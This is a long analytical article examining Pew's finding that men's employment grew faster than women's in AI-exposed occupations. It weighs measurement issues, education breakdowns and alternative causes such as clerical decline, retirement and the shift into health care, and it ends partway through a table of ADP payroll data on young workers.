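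The January 2026 update matters more for comparing men and women. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics applied the new population controls to December 2025, its estimate of employed men fell by 1,588,000, or 1.8%, while its estimate of employed women rose by 155,000, or 0.2%. The Census Bureau had begun using updated demographic information from the 2020 Census, which lowered its estimate of the male population, mostly at ages 25 to 54, and raised its estimate of the female population, particularly at ages 65 and over.

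Only six of the 41 months in Pew's second period use the new controls, so they directly lower men's average employment by only about 0.3%. The other 35 months are a bigger concern, because the update corrects errors going back to April 2020. If the CPS overcounted employed men by 1.8% and undercounted employed women by 0.2% in all 35, men's growth in Pew's analysis would be about 1.6 percentage points too high and women's about 0.2 points too low.

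In the reconstructed model, correcting for this would move the men's line down and the women's line up slightly. Growth per exposure point would stay at 6.3% for men and 0.2% for women, but the lines would cross at a score of about 1.1, close to that of home health aides, instead of 0.83. The claim that the gap widens with exposure is therefore more robust than any claim about the exposure score at which men start to do better.

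The miscounted men may not have been spread evenly across occupations, in which case the slopes would change. The new controls reduced the estimated number of employed White people by 3.8% and increased the estimated number of employed Asian people by 7.1%. Asian workers hold a large share of software jobs, so the update probably raised the count of software developers relative to construction laborers.

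A full correction is difficult. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* recalculates total employment back to April 2020 but does not separate men and women. BLS also advises against combining that series with data for March 2020 or earlier, which rules out a comparison with Pew's entire baseline.

The missing October 2025 survey and the less precise November one are a minor problem by comparison, because two months have little effect on an average over three and a half years. The Census Bureau did not collect the October data later, and only 64.0% of households responded in November, the lowest rate on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous year. The lower response and a temporary change in the weighting made the standard error of November's unemployment rate about 10% larger than usual.

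### The early baseline and a placebo comparison

Adkins describes 2017–19 as a time before the generative AI boom, but 2020, 2021 and nearly all of 2022 also came before it. About 70% of the time between the midpoints of the two periods had passed before ChatGPT existed.

Some of the change between the periods must therefore have other causes. A placebo comparison, which repeats the analysis over a period without widespread generative AI, could help show how much. A researcher would keep Pew's scores, baseline and model, but replace the later period with January through November 2022.

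If the gap had widened steadily since 2018, men's growth per exposure point would already have been about 4% in 2022, roughly two-thirds of Pew's 6.3%. A result near 4% for men and 0% for women in 2022 would mean that most of Pew's gap came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. If men and women had instead followed the same pattern until generative AI arrived, their growth per exposure point would have been equal in 2022. A result near zero for both would fit an effect of AI, but also anything else that began to affect men and women differently after 2022.

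An apparent AI effect has started early in other data too. According to Brookings, a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year.

A comparison ending in 2022 would be useful partly because it would cross the same change of occupation codes as Pew's, so a gap caused by faulty conversion would show up in both. However, the labor market was still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so a gap in that year could have been temporary.

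Comparing 2011–13 with 2017–19 would avoid both problems. The midpoints are six years apart, almost the same gap as in Pew's analysis, and the CPS used a single list of occupations throughout. If men's employment was already growing faster than women's in the occupations Pew now scores as highly exposed, the pattern would predate both the pandemic and generative AI.

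## Why the gap appears among workers without a bachelor's degree

Pew repeated its analysis for workers at three levels of education. The gender gap is widest among those with a high school diploma or less, about half as wide among those with some college, and almost nonexistent among those with a bachelor's degree.

### The estimates by education

The table gives growth per exposure point as Adkins reports it. The last column subtracts the women's figure from the men's.

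| Education | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% | 18.3 points |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% | 9.6 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) | 0.1 points |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% | 6.1 points |

The middle group in *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* includes both people with an associate degree, which usually takes two years, and people who attended college without earning a degree. These two groups were about the same size among employed women aged 25 and over in 2025, when 8.2 million had an associate degree and 8.7 million had some college but no degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

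In the same tables, 16.9 million employed women aged 25 and over had a high school diploma or less, 16.9 million had some college, and 33.3 million had at least a bachelor's degree. The figures for men were 26.5 million, 18.1 million and 31.9 million. Workers without a bachelor's degree made up half of these women and 58% of these men. A pattern confined to them could affect many people, depending on which jobs they hold.

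A log-linear model fits Pew's overall figures, and in that model the estimates compound with each point of exposure. If the same model applies to each education group, each point multiplies the ratio of later to earlier employment by 0.905 for women with a high school diploma or less and by 1.088 for men with the same education. Over the whole scale from 0 to 3.5, the ratio for these women would be about 30% lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the ratio for the men would be about 34% higher.

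The slopes do not give growth at a score of 0, so they do not show that women's employment fell by 30% in the most exposed jobs. Suppose that employment of women with a high school diploma or less had grown by 15% in the least exposed occupation. With a slope of −9.5% per point, it would still have grown by about 4% in an occupation with a score of 1, but would have fallen by about 6% in one with a score of 2. If employment had shrunk in the least exposed occupation, it would have shrunk even more everywhere else. Employment growth among women without degrees was lower in more exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, but the slope alone does not show at what score, if any, growth turned negative.

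Adkins's chart has no margins of error, but it marks only the graduates' estimates as not statistically significant. If the other four estimates passed the usual 5% test, each has a margin of error smaller than the estimate itself. The estimate for men with some college is 3.6%, so its plausible values would range at most from just above 0% to just over 7%. The difference between that estimate and the 8.8% for less educated men could easily be due to chance.

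The evidence for a gap between men and women is stronger. If the men's and women's errors are independent, the margin of error is at most about 13 points for the 18.3-point gap (the square root of 8.8² + 9.5²) and at most 7 points for the 9.6-point gap. Both gaps are therefore larger than chance would normally produce. For graduates, the same reasoning shows only that the margins are at least as large as the estimates, and they could be 1 point or 5. Pew found no clear relationship between exposure and employment for graduates, but that does not show that none exists.

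### Where workers without degrees are employed

Men and women without degrees mostly do different work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for 2025 show how uneven the split is in the jobs that Adkins gives as typical, the first three for men and the last three for women:

| Occupation | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 3,307,000 | 276,000 | 7.7% |
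| Construction laborers | 2,270,000 | 112,000 | 4.7% |
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 1,661,000 | 542,000 | 24.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 915,000 | 1,685,000 | 64.8% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 121,000 | 1,370,000 | 91.9% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 130,000 | 1,117,000 | 89.6% |

These counts include workers at every level of education, so they overstate the number without a bachelor's degree, probably most of all in customer service and secretarial work. The numbers of men and women come from multiplying each occupation's total by the published percentage.

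The three manual occupations employ 7.2 million men, or about 8% of all employed men, while the three office occupations employ 1.2 million, or a little over 1%. Among employed women, about 5% work in the three office occupations and about 1% in the manual ones.

Many women without degrees do hands-on work and many do office work, whereas men without degrees are much more often in manual jobs. An earlier Pew Research Center analysis of 2023 data found that the most common jobs for young women without a degree included nursing and home health aides as well as customer service representatives. In 2025 about 3.3 million women worked as nursing assistants, home health aides or personal care aides, compared with 4.2 million in the three office occupations. Home health aides have a fairly low exposure score.

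*When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) also found this difference, using another measure of exposure. In occupations where most workers are men, exposure generally rose with skill and pay. In occupations where most are women, it was about the same at all levels of skill and pay. Exposure to language models in particular was higher in female-dominated occupations. The paper suggests that women in low-paid jobs may therefore face more automation, but its evidence concerns what AI could do in those jobs, not changes in employment.

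Estimating how a group's employment varies with exposure requires workers from that group in both low- and high-exposure jobs. Millions of men without a bachelor's degree work in low-exposure jobs, but far fewer work in high-exposure ones. Under Pew's older exposure measure, half of workers without a high school diploma and a third of those with only a diploma were in the least exposed group of jobs. The highest-scoring occupations, such as accountant, software developer and financial manager, usually require a degree.

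The earlier Pew analysis of young workers found more occupational segregation among those without a bachelor's degree than among graduates, meaning that men and women without degrees were less likely to hold the same jobs. The gender gap in growth thus appears in the group in which it is hardest to compare men and women in the same occupation. The comparison is easiest in an occupation like customer service, with 915,000 men and 1,685,000 women, and much harder among secretaries.

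Even men and women in the same office jobs may be at different stages of their careers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of women in service occupations highest among 16- to 19-year-olds* (2026), 21% of employed women aged 35 to 44 work in sales and office occupations, and the share rises to 29% at 65 and over. For men, the share is highest among teenagers, at 22%, and falls to about 13% by ages 45 to 54. Anything that affects older and younger workers differently could therefore affect women's and men's employment in these jobs differently.

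### Large percentages of small groups

Pew's estimates are percentages, and a large percentage of a small group may be very few people. Suppose an occupation starts with 10 men and 200 women, and a few years later has 12 men and 190 women. Men's employment has grown by 20% and women's has fallen by 5%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Yet the occupation has gained only two men and lost ten women, and women still hold 94% of the jobs.

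The contrast is similar with realistic numbers. An 8.8% increase in the number of male secretaries in the table would add about 10,600 men, while a 9.5% decrease in the number of female secretaries would mean about 130,000 fewer women. A 1% change in the number of male construction laborers would be 22,700 men, more than twice the gain among male secretaries.

According to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, the gains for men without degrees in highly exposed occupations apply to a relatively small share of those men. This caveat applies less to women, because many more of them work in the middle and upper part of the exposure scale. If women's employment in office jobs did fall, the losses could involve far more people than the men's gains, even though the percentage changes for men and women with a high school diploma or less are almost equal in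 size.

Small groups are also difficult to measure. Dividing 480 occupations by sex and three levels of education produces 2,880 groups. With 163 million employed people in 2025, the average group contains about 57,000 workers, and most groups are smaller because a few large occupations raise the average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does not publish women's share of an occupation if the whole occupation has fewer than 50,000 workers. Pew pools about three years of monthly data in each period, which makes its counts more precise than those of a single year, but some groups are still tiny. Based on BLS figures, only about 1,600 men worked as medical secretaries in 2025 across all education levels, so in many months the survey may not have reached any of them.

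If Pew weights occupations equally, much of the evidence for the men's 8.8% could come from occupations that employ hardly any men without degrees.

Chance errors mostly average out over many occupations, but they can create false growth if a researcher averages simple percentage changes. Suppose an occupation has 10 men in both periods, but the survey is equally likely to show 8 or 12 in each. A rise from 8 to 12 is a 50% increase, while a fall from 12 to 8 is a 33% decrease. In the other two cases, the survey shows no change. The four equally likely outcomes average to growth of about 4%, even though the true number of men stayed the same.

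Among workers without degrees, this error would be related to exposure, because the small groups of men are mostly in office jobs with higher exposure scores and the small groups of women are mostly in manual jobs with lower scores. False growth in both would tilt the men's line upward and the women's line downward, which is the pattern Pew found. Using logarithms prevents this error, because a rise from 8 to 12 and a fall from 12 to 8 then cancel. Pew probably avoided it, since its overall figures fit a logarithmic model. Repeating the analysis with only the occupations that have at least, say, 20,000 men and 20,000 women without degrees would be an easy way to confirm that small groups do not produce the gap.

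### Why women's overall figure is near zero

Women's employment changes by −9.5%, −6.0% and +0.7% per point of exposure in the three education groups, yet the figure for all women is +0.2%. Weighted by the number of employed women in each group, the three figures average about −3.6%. The average would reach +0.2% only if graduates made up more than nine-tenths of employed women, rather than half. The men's overall figure is also higher than their weighted average, but the difference is smaller (6.3% compared with about 4.2%).

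The gap probably appears because the mix of education levels also changes with AI exposure. In an invented example, two jobs each start with 100 women. Most of the women in the low-exposure job have no bachelor's degree, while most in the high-exposure job have one.

| | Low-exposure job | High-exposure job |
|---|---|---|
| Women without a degree | 80 → 76 (−5%) | 40 → 32 (−20%) |
| Women with a degree | 20 → 24 (+20%) | 60 → 72 (+20%) |
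| All women | 100 → 100 (0%) | 100 → 104 (+4%) |

Women without degrees do much worse in the high-exposure job than in the other, while graduates do equally well in both. Women's total employment still grows more in the high-exposure job because it starts with more graduates, whose employment is growing.

In general, growth in an occupation's total employment is

total growth = s × g + (1 − s) × n

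where s is the share of workers with a degree at the start, g is graduates' growth and n is growth among workers without a degree. When exposure rises, g and n can change, but so can s. In the example, the worse result for women without degrees lowers total growth by 9 percentage points between the two jobs, since their growth is 15 points lower and they make up 60% of the women on average. The larger share of graduates raises it by 13 points. The sum is the 4-point difference in the last row.

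Both parts of the explanation are necessary. If half the women in each job had a degree at the start, total employment would grow by 7.5% in the low-exposure job and 0% in the high-exposure one, so overall growth would fall with exposure. It would also fall with exposure if the number of graduates had stayed the same in both jobs, because total employment would then change by −4% in the low-exposure job and −8% in the high-exposure one.

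Graduates' share very plausibly rises with exposure, because many of the top-scoring occupations usually require a degree. The discrepancy in Pew's figures suggests that graduates' employment also grew faster than other workers', perhaps because graduates replaced workers without degrees in the same occupation. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason. Some of the discrepancy could also come from how Pew weights occupations, since the average above is based on numbers of workers.

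In the table, graduates' employment grew by 20% in both jobs, so the slope is zero. Pew's near-zero slopes for graduates similarly suggest that their employment changed at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. The slopes don't show whether graduates' employment rose or fell overall.

Women's overall figure of 0.2% masks a steep negative relationship between exposure and employment for half of employed women, so it could be misread as showing that exposure made no difference to women's employment. The separate estimates are more useful than the overall one for deciding which women may need help.

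### What "driven largely by" can mean

The web summary of Smith's article describes the gap as "driven largely by workers without a bachelor's degree". This is a fair description of where the gap is found, since men's and women's slopes differ by 18.3 points in the least educated group and 9.6 in the middle group, but by only 0.1 among graduates.

The phrase also does not imply that men without degrees got most of the jobs that men gained in exposed occupations. For example, a highly exposed occupation might have 900 male graduates and 100 men without degrees. If employment grows by 10% among the graduates and 30% among the other men, the occupation gains 90 graduates and 30 men without degrees. Employment grows three times as fast among men without degrees, but graduates get three-quarters of the added jobs. Pew would have to report changes in the number of workers by sex, education and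 exposure to show which group gained more jobs.

Women with and without degrees differ in age, experience and employer, so the estimates do not show that a degree itself protects women from AI. The two groups may also do different work under the same job title. If, in customer service, women without degrees more often answer routine billing questions while graduates handle complicated complaints from business clients, part of the apparent effect of education could be a difference in exposure that the score does not measure.

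Adkins explains the pattern by noting that men and women without degrees tend to work in different occupations. That alone does not explain why their employment moves in opposite directions as the score rises. The two groups would also have to hold different jobs with similar scores, or something would have to affect men and women differently in exposed jobs. Pew could test this by re-estimating the slopes using only occupations that employ many men and many women without degrees. If the gap disappeared, the cause would probably be which exposed occupations had grown, but if it remained, the explanation would have to apply to men and women in the same occupation.

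## What could produce the gap

Several familiar trends could explain why women without a degree lose office jobs. Fewer of them explain why men in those jobs do better.

### The within-occupation test

Suppose an occupation has 100 men and 300 women, and AI takes over a fifth of the work. If employers cut a fifth of each group, 80 men and 240 women remain. Women lose three times as many jobs as men, but both groups shrink by 20%, so the gender gap in growth is zero. A gap appears only if men's share of the occupation changes. Pew's figures for the top of the exposure scale imply that if men started with 30% of an occupation's jobs, they would have ended with about 33%.

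AI eliminating office jobs can't explain Pew's result on its own, even though most office workers are women. It would do so only if Pew had pooled different occupations. Suppose two occupations have the same exposure score. One has 190 women and 10 men and shrinks by 20%, while the other has 10 women and 190 men and grows by 10%. Within each occupation, employment changes at the same rate for men and women. When the two are combined, however, women's employment falls from 200 to 163 and men's rises from 200 to 217, a gap of 27 percentage points.

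Pew compared men and women within occupations, which should keep differences in the jobs they hold from producing the gap. The estimates by education may still have a milder version of this problem. Pew may have left out groups with no respondents, such as men without a degree in a small clerical occupation. If so, the men's and women's estimates cover partly different occupations, and the decline of an office job held almost entirely by women could lower only the women's estimate.

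Customer service is a good occupation for a closer look, because it employs many men and many women and is highly exposed to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series for women and the matching series for men give these yearly counts of full-time employees:

| Year | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 645,000 | 1,219,000 | 34.6% |
| 2022 | 739,000 | 1,357,000 | 35.3% |
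| 2023 | 731,000 | 1,426,000 | 33.9% |
| 2024 | 651,000 | 1,284,000 | 33.6% |
| 2025 | 683,000 | 1,244,000 | 35.4% |

Between 2023 and 2025, employment as bank tellers fell by 13% for women and 7% for men. Between 2022 and 2025, it fell by about 8% for both. Men's share of teller jobs shows no clear trend, but this does not contradict Pew. At the tellers' score, the reconstructed model gives a 5-point gap in growth. That gap would raise men's share by only about 1 percentage point, less than the share moved between 2024 and 2025. Pew's result depends on small shifts across hundreds of occupations, so data from a single occupation can't confirm or refute it.

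Payroll figures by industry show a similar gap, though not only in highly exposed industries. From July 2024 to July 2025, women's jobs in professional and business services fell by 1.3% and all jobs there by 0.3%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Professional & business services jobs are being shed fastest*. Since women held 45.7% of the jobs, men's must have grown by about 0.5%. Women's jobs also fell faster in manufacturing, by 1.8% compared with 0.9% for all jobs. An industry contains many occupations, so these figures cannot show whether men and women with the same job title fared differently.

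### AI replacing clerical tasks

Generative AI can draft letters, take minutes and answer routine inquiries, so a firm that adopts it may need fewer office staff. *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University who uses Copilot and ChatGPT to take meeting notes. Work that used to take her hours now takes less than five minutes. She still has her job, but employment would fall if a manager with three assistants decided that two were enough.

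Such cuts would open a gap within an occupation only if they fell more heavily on women than on men with the same job title. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, gives a reason to expect this. Women more often hold "outsider" jobs, such as part-time and fixed-term posts, and employers are more likely to cut these than secure jobs when AI can do the work. The report bases this theory on earlier research and does not test it on US employment data.

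If AI is replacing women in this way, the gap should have opened after 2022 and widened as adoption spread. Women's losses should also be larger in part-time jobs than in full-time ones. The CPS records working hours, so Pew could estimate job growth separately for full-time and part-time workers.

There is little direct evidence of what produced the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that young workers' job losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, but that finding concerns age, not sex. CBS News quotes Ben May of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who saw little evidence that firms were replacing significant numbers of workers with AI. AI adoption has risen since then, so his assessment may be out of date.

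Surveys disagree about how much office workers use AI. The American Society of Administrative Professionals (ASAP) reports in *The AI Conversation Is Missing Something About Administrative Professionals* that more than three-quarters of people in the field use AI daily, but Bick and colleagues found far lower use among medical secretaries. ASAP is a professional association, and its survey respondents are probably keener on new tools than the average secretary.

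AI replacing workers would not explain why employment growth among men without a degree was higher in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Software that takes over reception work can reduce the number of female receptionists, but it does not by itself raise the number of male ones.

### The long decline of office work

Office employment was falling long before generative AI. About 3.5 million people worked as secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004, nearly 97% of them women, and Savage reports that the number had fallen to 2.1 million by 2024. That is a decline of about 2.5% a year. At that rate, the number would fall by about 15% in the roughly six years between the midpoints of Pew's two periods, even without generative AI.

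Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings, told CBS News that clerical occupations "have been under attack for a long time" and that AI would continue a decades-long pattern. Emily Rolen, a BLS economist who works on employment projections, gives a similar account in Savage's article. Word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling software each let an office do the same work with fewer people.

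This decline could produce Pew's gap only if it hit women harder than men in the same jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts of women and men who work full time in office and administrative support suggest that it did:

| Year | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.07 million | 11.89 million | 25.5% |
| 2020 | 3.45 million | 8.76 million | 28.2% |
| 2023 | 3.78 million | 8.74 million | 30.2% |
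| 2025 | 3.86 million | 8.95 million | 30.1% |

Men's share of employment in this group was rising well before ChatGPT, because women's employment fell by 26% from 2000 to 2020 while men's fell by 15%. The January 2020 change in occupation codes probably hides part of that rise, because it moved stock clerks, who are mostly men, out of the group. The men's figure for 2025 is the total for both sexes minus the women's figure.

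The timing after 2020 is more informative because the occupation codes stayed the same. Men's employment grew by about 10% between 2020 and 2023, while women's did not grow. Since 2023, both have grown by about 2%. In these figures, men's lead had already appeared by 2023. If AI had caused it, most of it should have appeared later, as more workplaces adopted AI.

Women's employment in this group fell from 9.78 million in 2019 to 8.76 million in 2020, and its 2023–25 average was also 8.76 million. The new codes and the pandemic each explain part of the drop between 2019 and 2020, but generative AI cannot explain any of it.

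These counts cover all levels of education and a broad group of jobs, from secretaries to postal workers. A gap in the group could come from faster growth in the office jobs that men tend to hold, even if men's share of each occupation stayed the same. Among secretaries, however, men's share seems to have risen, from a little over 3% in 2004 to about 8% in 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out legal, medical and executive secretaries, so the comparison is rough.

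### Graduates replacing women who retire

Women who started office work decades ago often had only a high school diploma. When they retire, employers can choose from many more college graduates than were available then. Suppose an occupation has 100 women without a degree, and 20 of them retire over six years. If employers replace them with 10 graduates and 10 women without a degree, the number of women without a degree falls by 10%, even though nobody was laid off and the occupation is as large as before.

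Retirement could produce a gap between men and women without a degree, because women in office jobs tend to be older than men in those jobs, so more of them would have reached retirement during Pew's study. Savage reports that 34% of secretaries and administrative assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23% of all workers.

A weak market for graduates would speed up the process. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Some may have taken jobs that once went to people without a degree. AI could then push graduates out of better-paid work and into an occupation where it had replaced nobody, reducing the employment of women without a degree there.

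If graduates were replacing other women mainly in exposed occupations, one might expect the employment of female graduates to rise with exposure. Pew found no clear sign that it does. This is evidence against replacement, but a linear trend could fail to detect it. In a clerical occupation with 300 women without a degree and 100 female graduates, replacing a tenth of the women without a degree with graduates would increase the number of graduates by 30%. In a profession with 30 women without a degree and 370 female graduates, the same rate of replacement would increase it by less than 1%. The effect would be largest around the middle of the exposure scale, where many clerical jobs are, and very small at the top.

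Something like this may have happened in customer service. The number of women working full time in the occupation rose 6%, from an average of 1.24 million in 2017–19 to 1.32 million in 2023–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pew's estimates, however, suggest weak growth there among women without a degree. A rising number of graduates would explain the difference. Counts by age and education within each occupation would show whether replacement is the cause. If it is, the losses should be mostly among women over 55, and graduates should fill most of the vacancies.

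### The shift to health care

Women without a degree mostly work in offices or in hands-on jobs such as home care, and recent job growth has been in care. Between February 2025 and February 2026, women gained 298,000 jobs and men lost 142,000, for a net gain of 156,000, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. Over the two years to February 2026, women gained 814,000 of the 1.2 million jobs added, largely because of growth in health care and social assistance.

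Household survey data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that the number of women in health care support jobs, such as home health aide, rose by 298,000 between 2023 and 2024, in the middle of Pew's later period. The number in health practitioner and technical jobs rose by 273,000. Together these gains exceeded the 496,000 increase in women's total employment. Over the same year, women's employment fell by 218,000 in sales and by 57,000 in office work.

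A fairly small movement of workers would affect Pew's estimates. If 5% of the 4.2 million women in customer service, secretarial and reception jobs moved into care work, those three occupations would lose 210,000 women, which is less than one year's growth in the number of women in health care support. The move would lower women's employment growth in the more exposed jobs and raise it in the less exposed ones. If men in the same offices stayed where they were, women's employment growth in the more exposed jobs would fall behind men's.

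Men seem less likely to make this move. In Axios' *It's a woman's economy now*, Laura Ullrich of Indeed points out that 95% of speech-language pathologists are women, although the job can pay six figures. The article says men have been reluctant to take jobs people see as women's work.

These figures don't show that women left offices for hospitals. The new care workers could be young women in their first jobs, or women who were not working before. Health care also creates some AI-exposed jobs. Savage notes that BLS expects the number of medical secretaries and administrative assistants to grow by 4% by 2034, but other secretarial employment to keep falling.

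Pay data could help show whether women were leaving office jobs for better opportunities or because employers needed fewer office workers. If care jobs were drawing women away, employers would have had to raise office pay to keep their staff. If AI was reducing demand for office workers, their pay should have grown more slowly than pay for similar workers elsewhere.

Weak job growth for men in the least exposed occupations could also contribute to the gap, because it makes men's growth per exposure point larger even if nothing changes in offices. Axios reports flat or negative job growth in construction and manufacturing over the year to early 2026, and says the immigration crackdown pushed many men out of the workforce. However, the crackdown could have affected at most 17 of the 41 months in Pew's later period.

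New population controls can account for all of the even larger decline in men's employment in the latest household survey counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker* puts the number of employed men at 87.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 85.8 million a year later, a drop of 1.3 million. The controls, introduced in January 2026, lowered the estimate for men by about 1.6 million. Indeed's figures come from employers' payrolls and do not have this problem.

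### AI use and AI hiring

Men might do better in exposed occupations because they make more use of AI. An employer choosing between two customer service agents may prefer the one who handles more inquiries with its help. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that similar shares of men and women use chatbots at all, but that men use them more often:

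| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% |
| Use them for tasks at work (employed adults) | 40% | 35% |
| Say chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |
| Extremely or very confident using them | 22% | 15% |

Two years earlier, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot, and women have since nearly caught up. But they are still 22% less likely than men to use AI regularly at work, Fortune (2026) reports.

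Men may also get more credit for using AI. Seo and Chung cite a study in which UK evaluators who saw identical CVs that the supposed applicants had prepared with AI were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. Managers also encourage men more than women to use AI, according to the report. Both could affect who gets hired or promoted within an occupation.

The difference between men's and women's use of chatbots at work is too small to explain much of Pew's gap. Men are only 5 percentage points more likely to use them for work, so to produce a 6-point gap in growth, employment would have to grow by 120 percentage points more among users than among nonusers. Even if the difference in use were 15 points, employment would have to grow by 40 points more among users. But the survey compares all employed men with all employed women, and the difference could be larger within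 particular clerical occupations. If use of AI drives the gap, the gap should be widest in the occupations where men's adoption most exceeds women's. A survey of adoption by occupation and sex could test this.

LinkedIn found that in 2025, women made up 26% of US hires into jobs that involve building or managing AI, compared with 50% of hires into other occupations. The CPS would count many of these new workers as software developers or managers, which would raise men's employment in highly exposed occupations.

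This cannot explain a gap among workers without a degree, because 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, by LinkedIn's own count. Its effect should appear among graduates, but Pew found almost no difference between men and women in that group. AI jobs are also only a small part of the labor market, as Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) points out. Data annotation, one of the lower-paid AI jobs, has roughly equal numbers of men and women.

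### The pandemic, remote work and child care

The pandemic initially reduced women's employment more than men's. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, this was because hotels, restaurants and shops employed many women, and because mothers did most of the extra caregiving when schools and daycare centers closed. Some women who left office jobs in 2020 may have retired early or later found different work. The counts of full-time office workers fit this explanation, since men's employment recovered strongly by 2023 and women's did not.

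Child care problems alone would not produce a gap that widens with exposure. A mother who cannot find or afford child care may have to quit whether she is a cook or a receptionist. The problems would have to be worse in office jobs, perhaps because care workers can more easily take evening and weekend shifts, when a partner is home. If child care matters, the gap should be widest among parents of young children and small among older workers, the opposite of what retirement would produce. The CPS records whether respondents have children at home, so Pew could make this comparison.

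Remote work could affect the gap in either direction. Working from home helps some mothers keep office jobs, and an order to return to the office may lead them to quit. Remote work also lets employers hire office staff abroad. One US software company in Savage's article employs an executive assistant in El Salvador through a firm that matches Latin American assistants with US companies. The CPS does not count workers abroad, so such hiring would look like a loss of clerical jobs, which are highly exposed to AI.

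Graduates are more likely than other workers to have jobs they can do from home. If remote work were the main cause of the gap, Pew should have found a gap among graduates too. It did not, so remote work is a weaker explanation than the uneven recovery from 2020. A more direct test would compare occupations that have similar exposure scores but differ in how much of the work people can do at home.

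### Men and women entering each other's jobs

The gap could also arise without AI or a decline in office work. If men and women gradually enter jobs held mostly by the other sex, each sex will have higher percentage growth in the jobs where it started as the minority. Among workers without a degree, men are the minority in many exposed office jobs, and women are the minority in most of the less exposed manual jobs. This would produce a gap in men's favor at high exposure scores and in women's favor at low scores, as in Pew's overall figures.

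Cerquitelli found higher exposure to language models in female-dominated occupations. In a statistical model that includes exposure but not women's share of each occupation, an apparent effect of exposure may therefore come from the share of jobs women held at the start.

Recent figures give this idea only mixed support. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that between 2023 and 2024, women's employment in installation, maintenance and repair rose by 9%, from 203,000 to 222,000, while men's stayed at 4.68 million. In office and administrative support, however, men's employment fell by 2.2% and women's by 0.5%, the opposite of what mixing would produce. Data USA's *Office & Administrative Support Occupations* instead shows men's employment in this work rising from 4.43 million to 4.48 million over the same period, an increase within the margin of error, with almost no change for women. One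 year is too short to detect such a gradual trend, and men's reluctance to enter health care suggests that mixing is slow in at least some jobs.

Pew could test this explanation with data it already has by adding women's share of each occupation in 2017–19 to its model. If growth per exposure point then became similar for men and women, the original difference would have reflected the kind of job women used to dominate, rather than exposure itself. If the difference remained, Pew could rule out mixing as the main cause.

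### How the causes could combine

Several of these causes could operate in the same office. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 women without a degree and 20 of them retire over six years. The company has bought software that drafts routine letters, so it fills only 14 of the vacancies. Six of those jobs go to female graduates and eight to women without a degree. Three more women without a degree leave for hospital jobs, and the company replaces them with young men with the same education. It now employs 85 women without a degree and three more men than before.

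There is no single correct way to divide the 15 lost jobs among retirement, AI, graduate hiring and health care. The company might have kept all its staff despite the software if nobody had retired, and it might have hired more women without degrees if it hadn't adopted the software. Anyone estimating AI's effect would have to specify which of the other changes would have happened anyway.

Following individual workers would help to separate the causes. CPS households return to the survey after a break, so researchers can often compare a person's answers with those from the same month a year earlier. They could see how many women without a degree who worked in exposed occupations had retired, become unemployed or moved into care work a year later. They could also see whether people who had newly entered those occupations were graduates, men from manual jobs or young people starting work.

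The CPS follows addresses rather than people, so this method loses anyone who moves house, and a small change in how a respondent describes a job can look like a change of occupation. Researchers would need to pool several years of data to get enough cases. Even then, the data would not show whether a clerk lost work to a chatbot or to older scheduling software. Showing that would require employers' staffing records from before and after each firm adopted generative AI, with separate counts of men and women in each job.

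## What other employment data show

Payroll records can fill some gaps in the household survey. ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, has monthly counts of workers by sex and occupation at thousands of firms, although its records do not show which firms use AI. In July 2026, researchers published the first breakdown of these counts by sex, which showed that young women's employment had grown more slowly than young men's in both AI-exposed and unexposed occupations.

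### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The figures appear in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab and ADP Research update every month. The sample consists of 25,000 firms with five years of records at ADP. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupation the researchers could identify. The researchers ranked more than 730 occupations by AI exposure and split them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. The most exposed group employed 38.3% of the workers, and the least exposed group employed 6.4%.

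Among workers aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Another 21.2% of women and 18.1% of men work in the next group. Women's employment has grown more slowly than men's in all five groups. The lab gives these rates for the two ends of the ranking:

| Occupations and period | Women aged 22–25 | Men aged 22–25 | Gender gap in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
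| Most exposed, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
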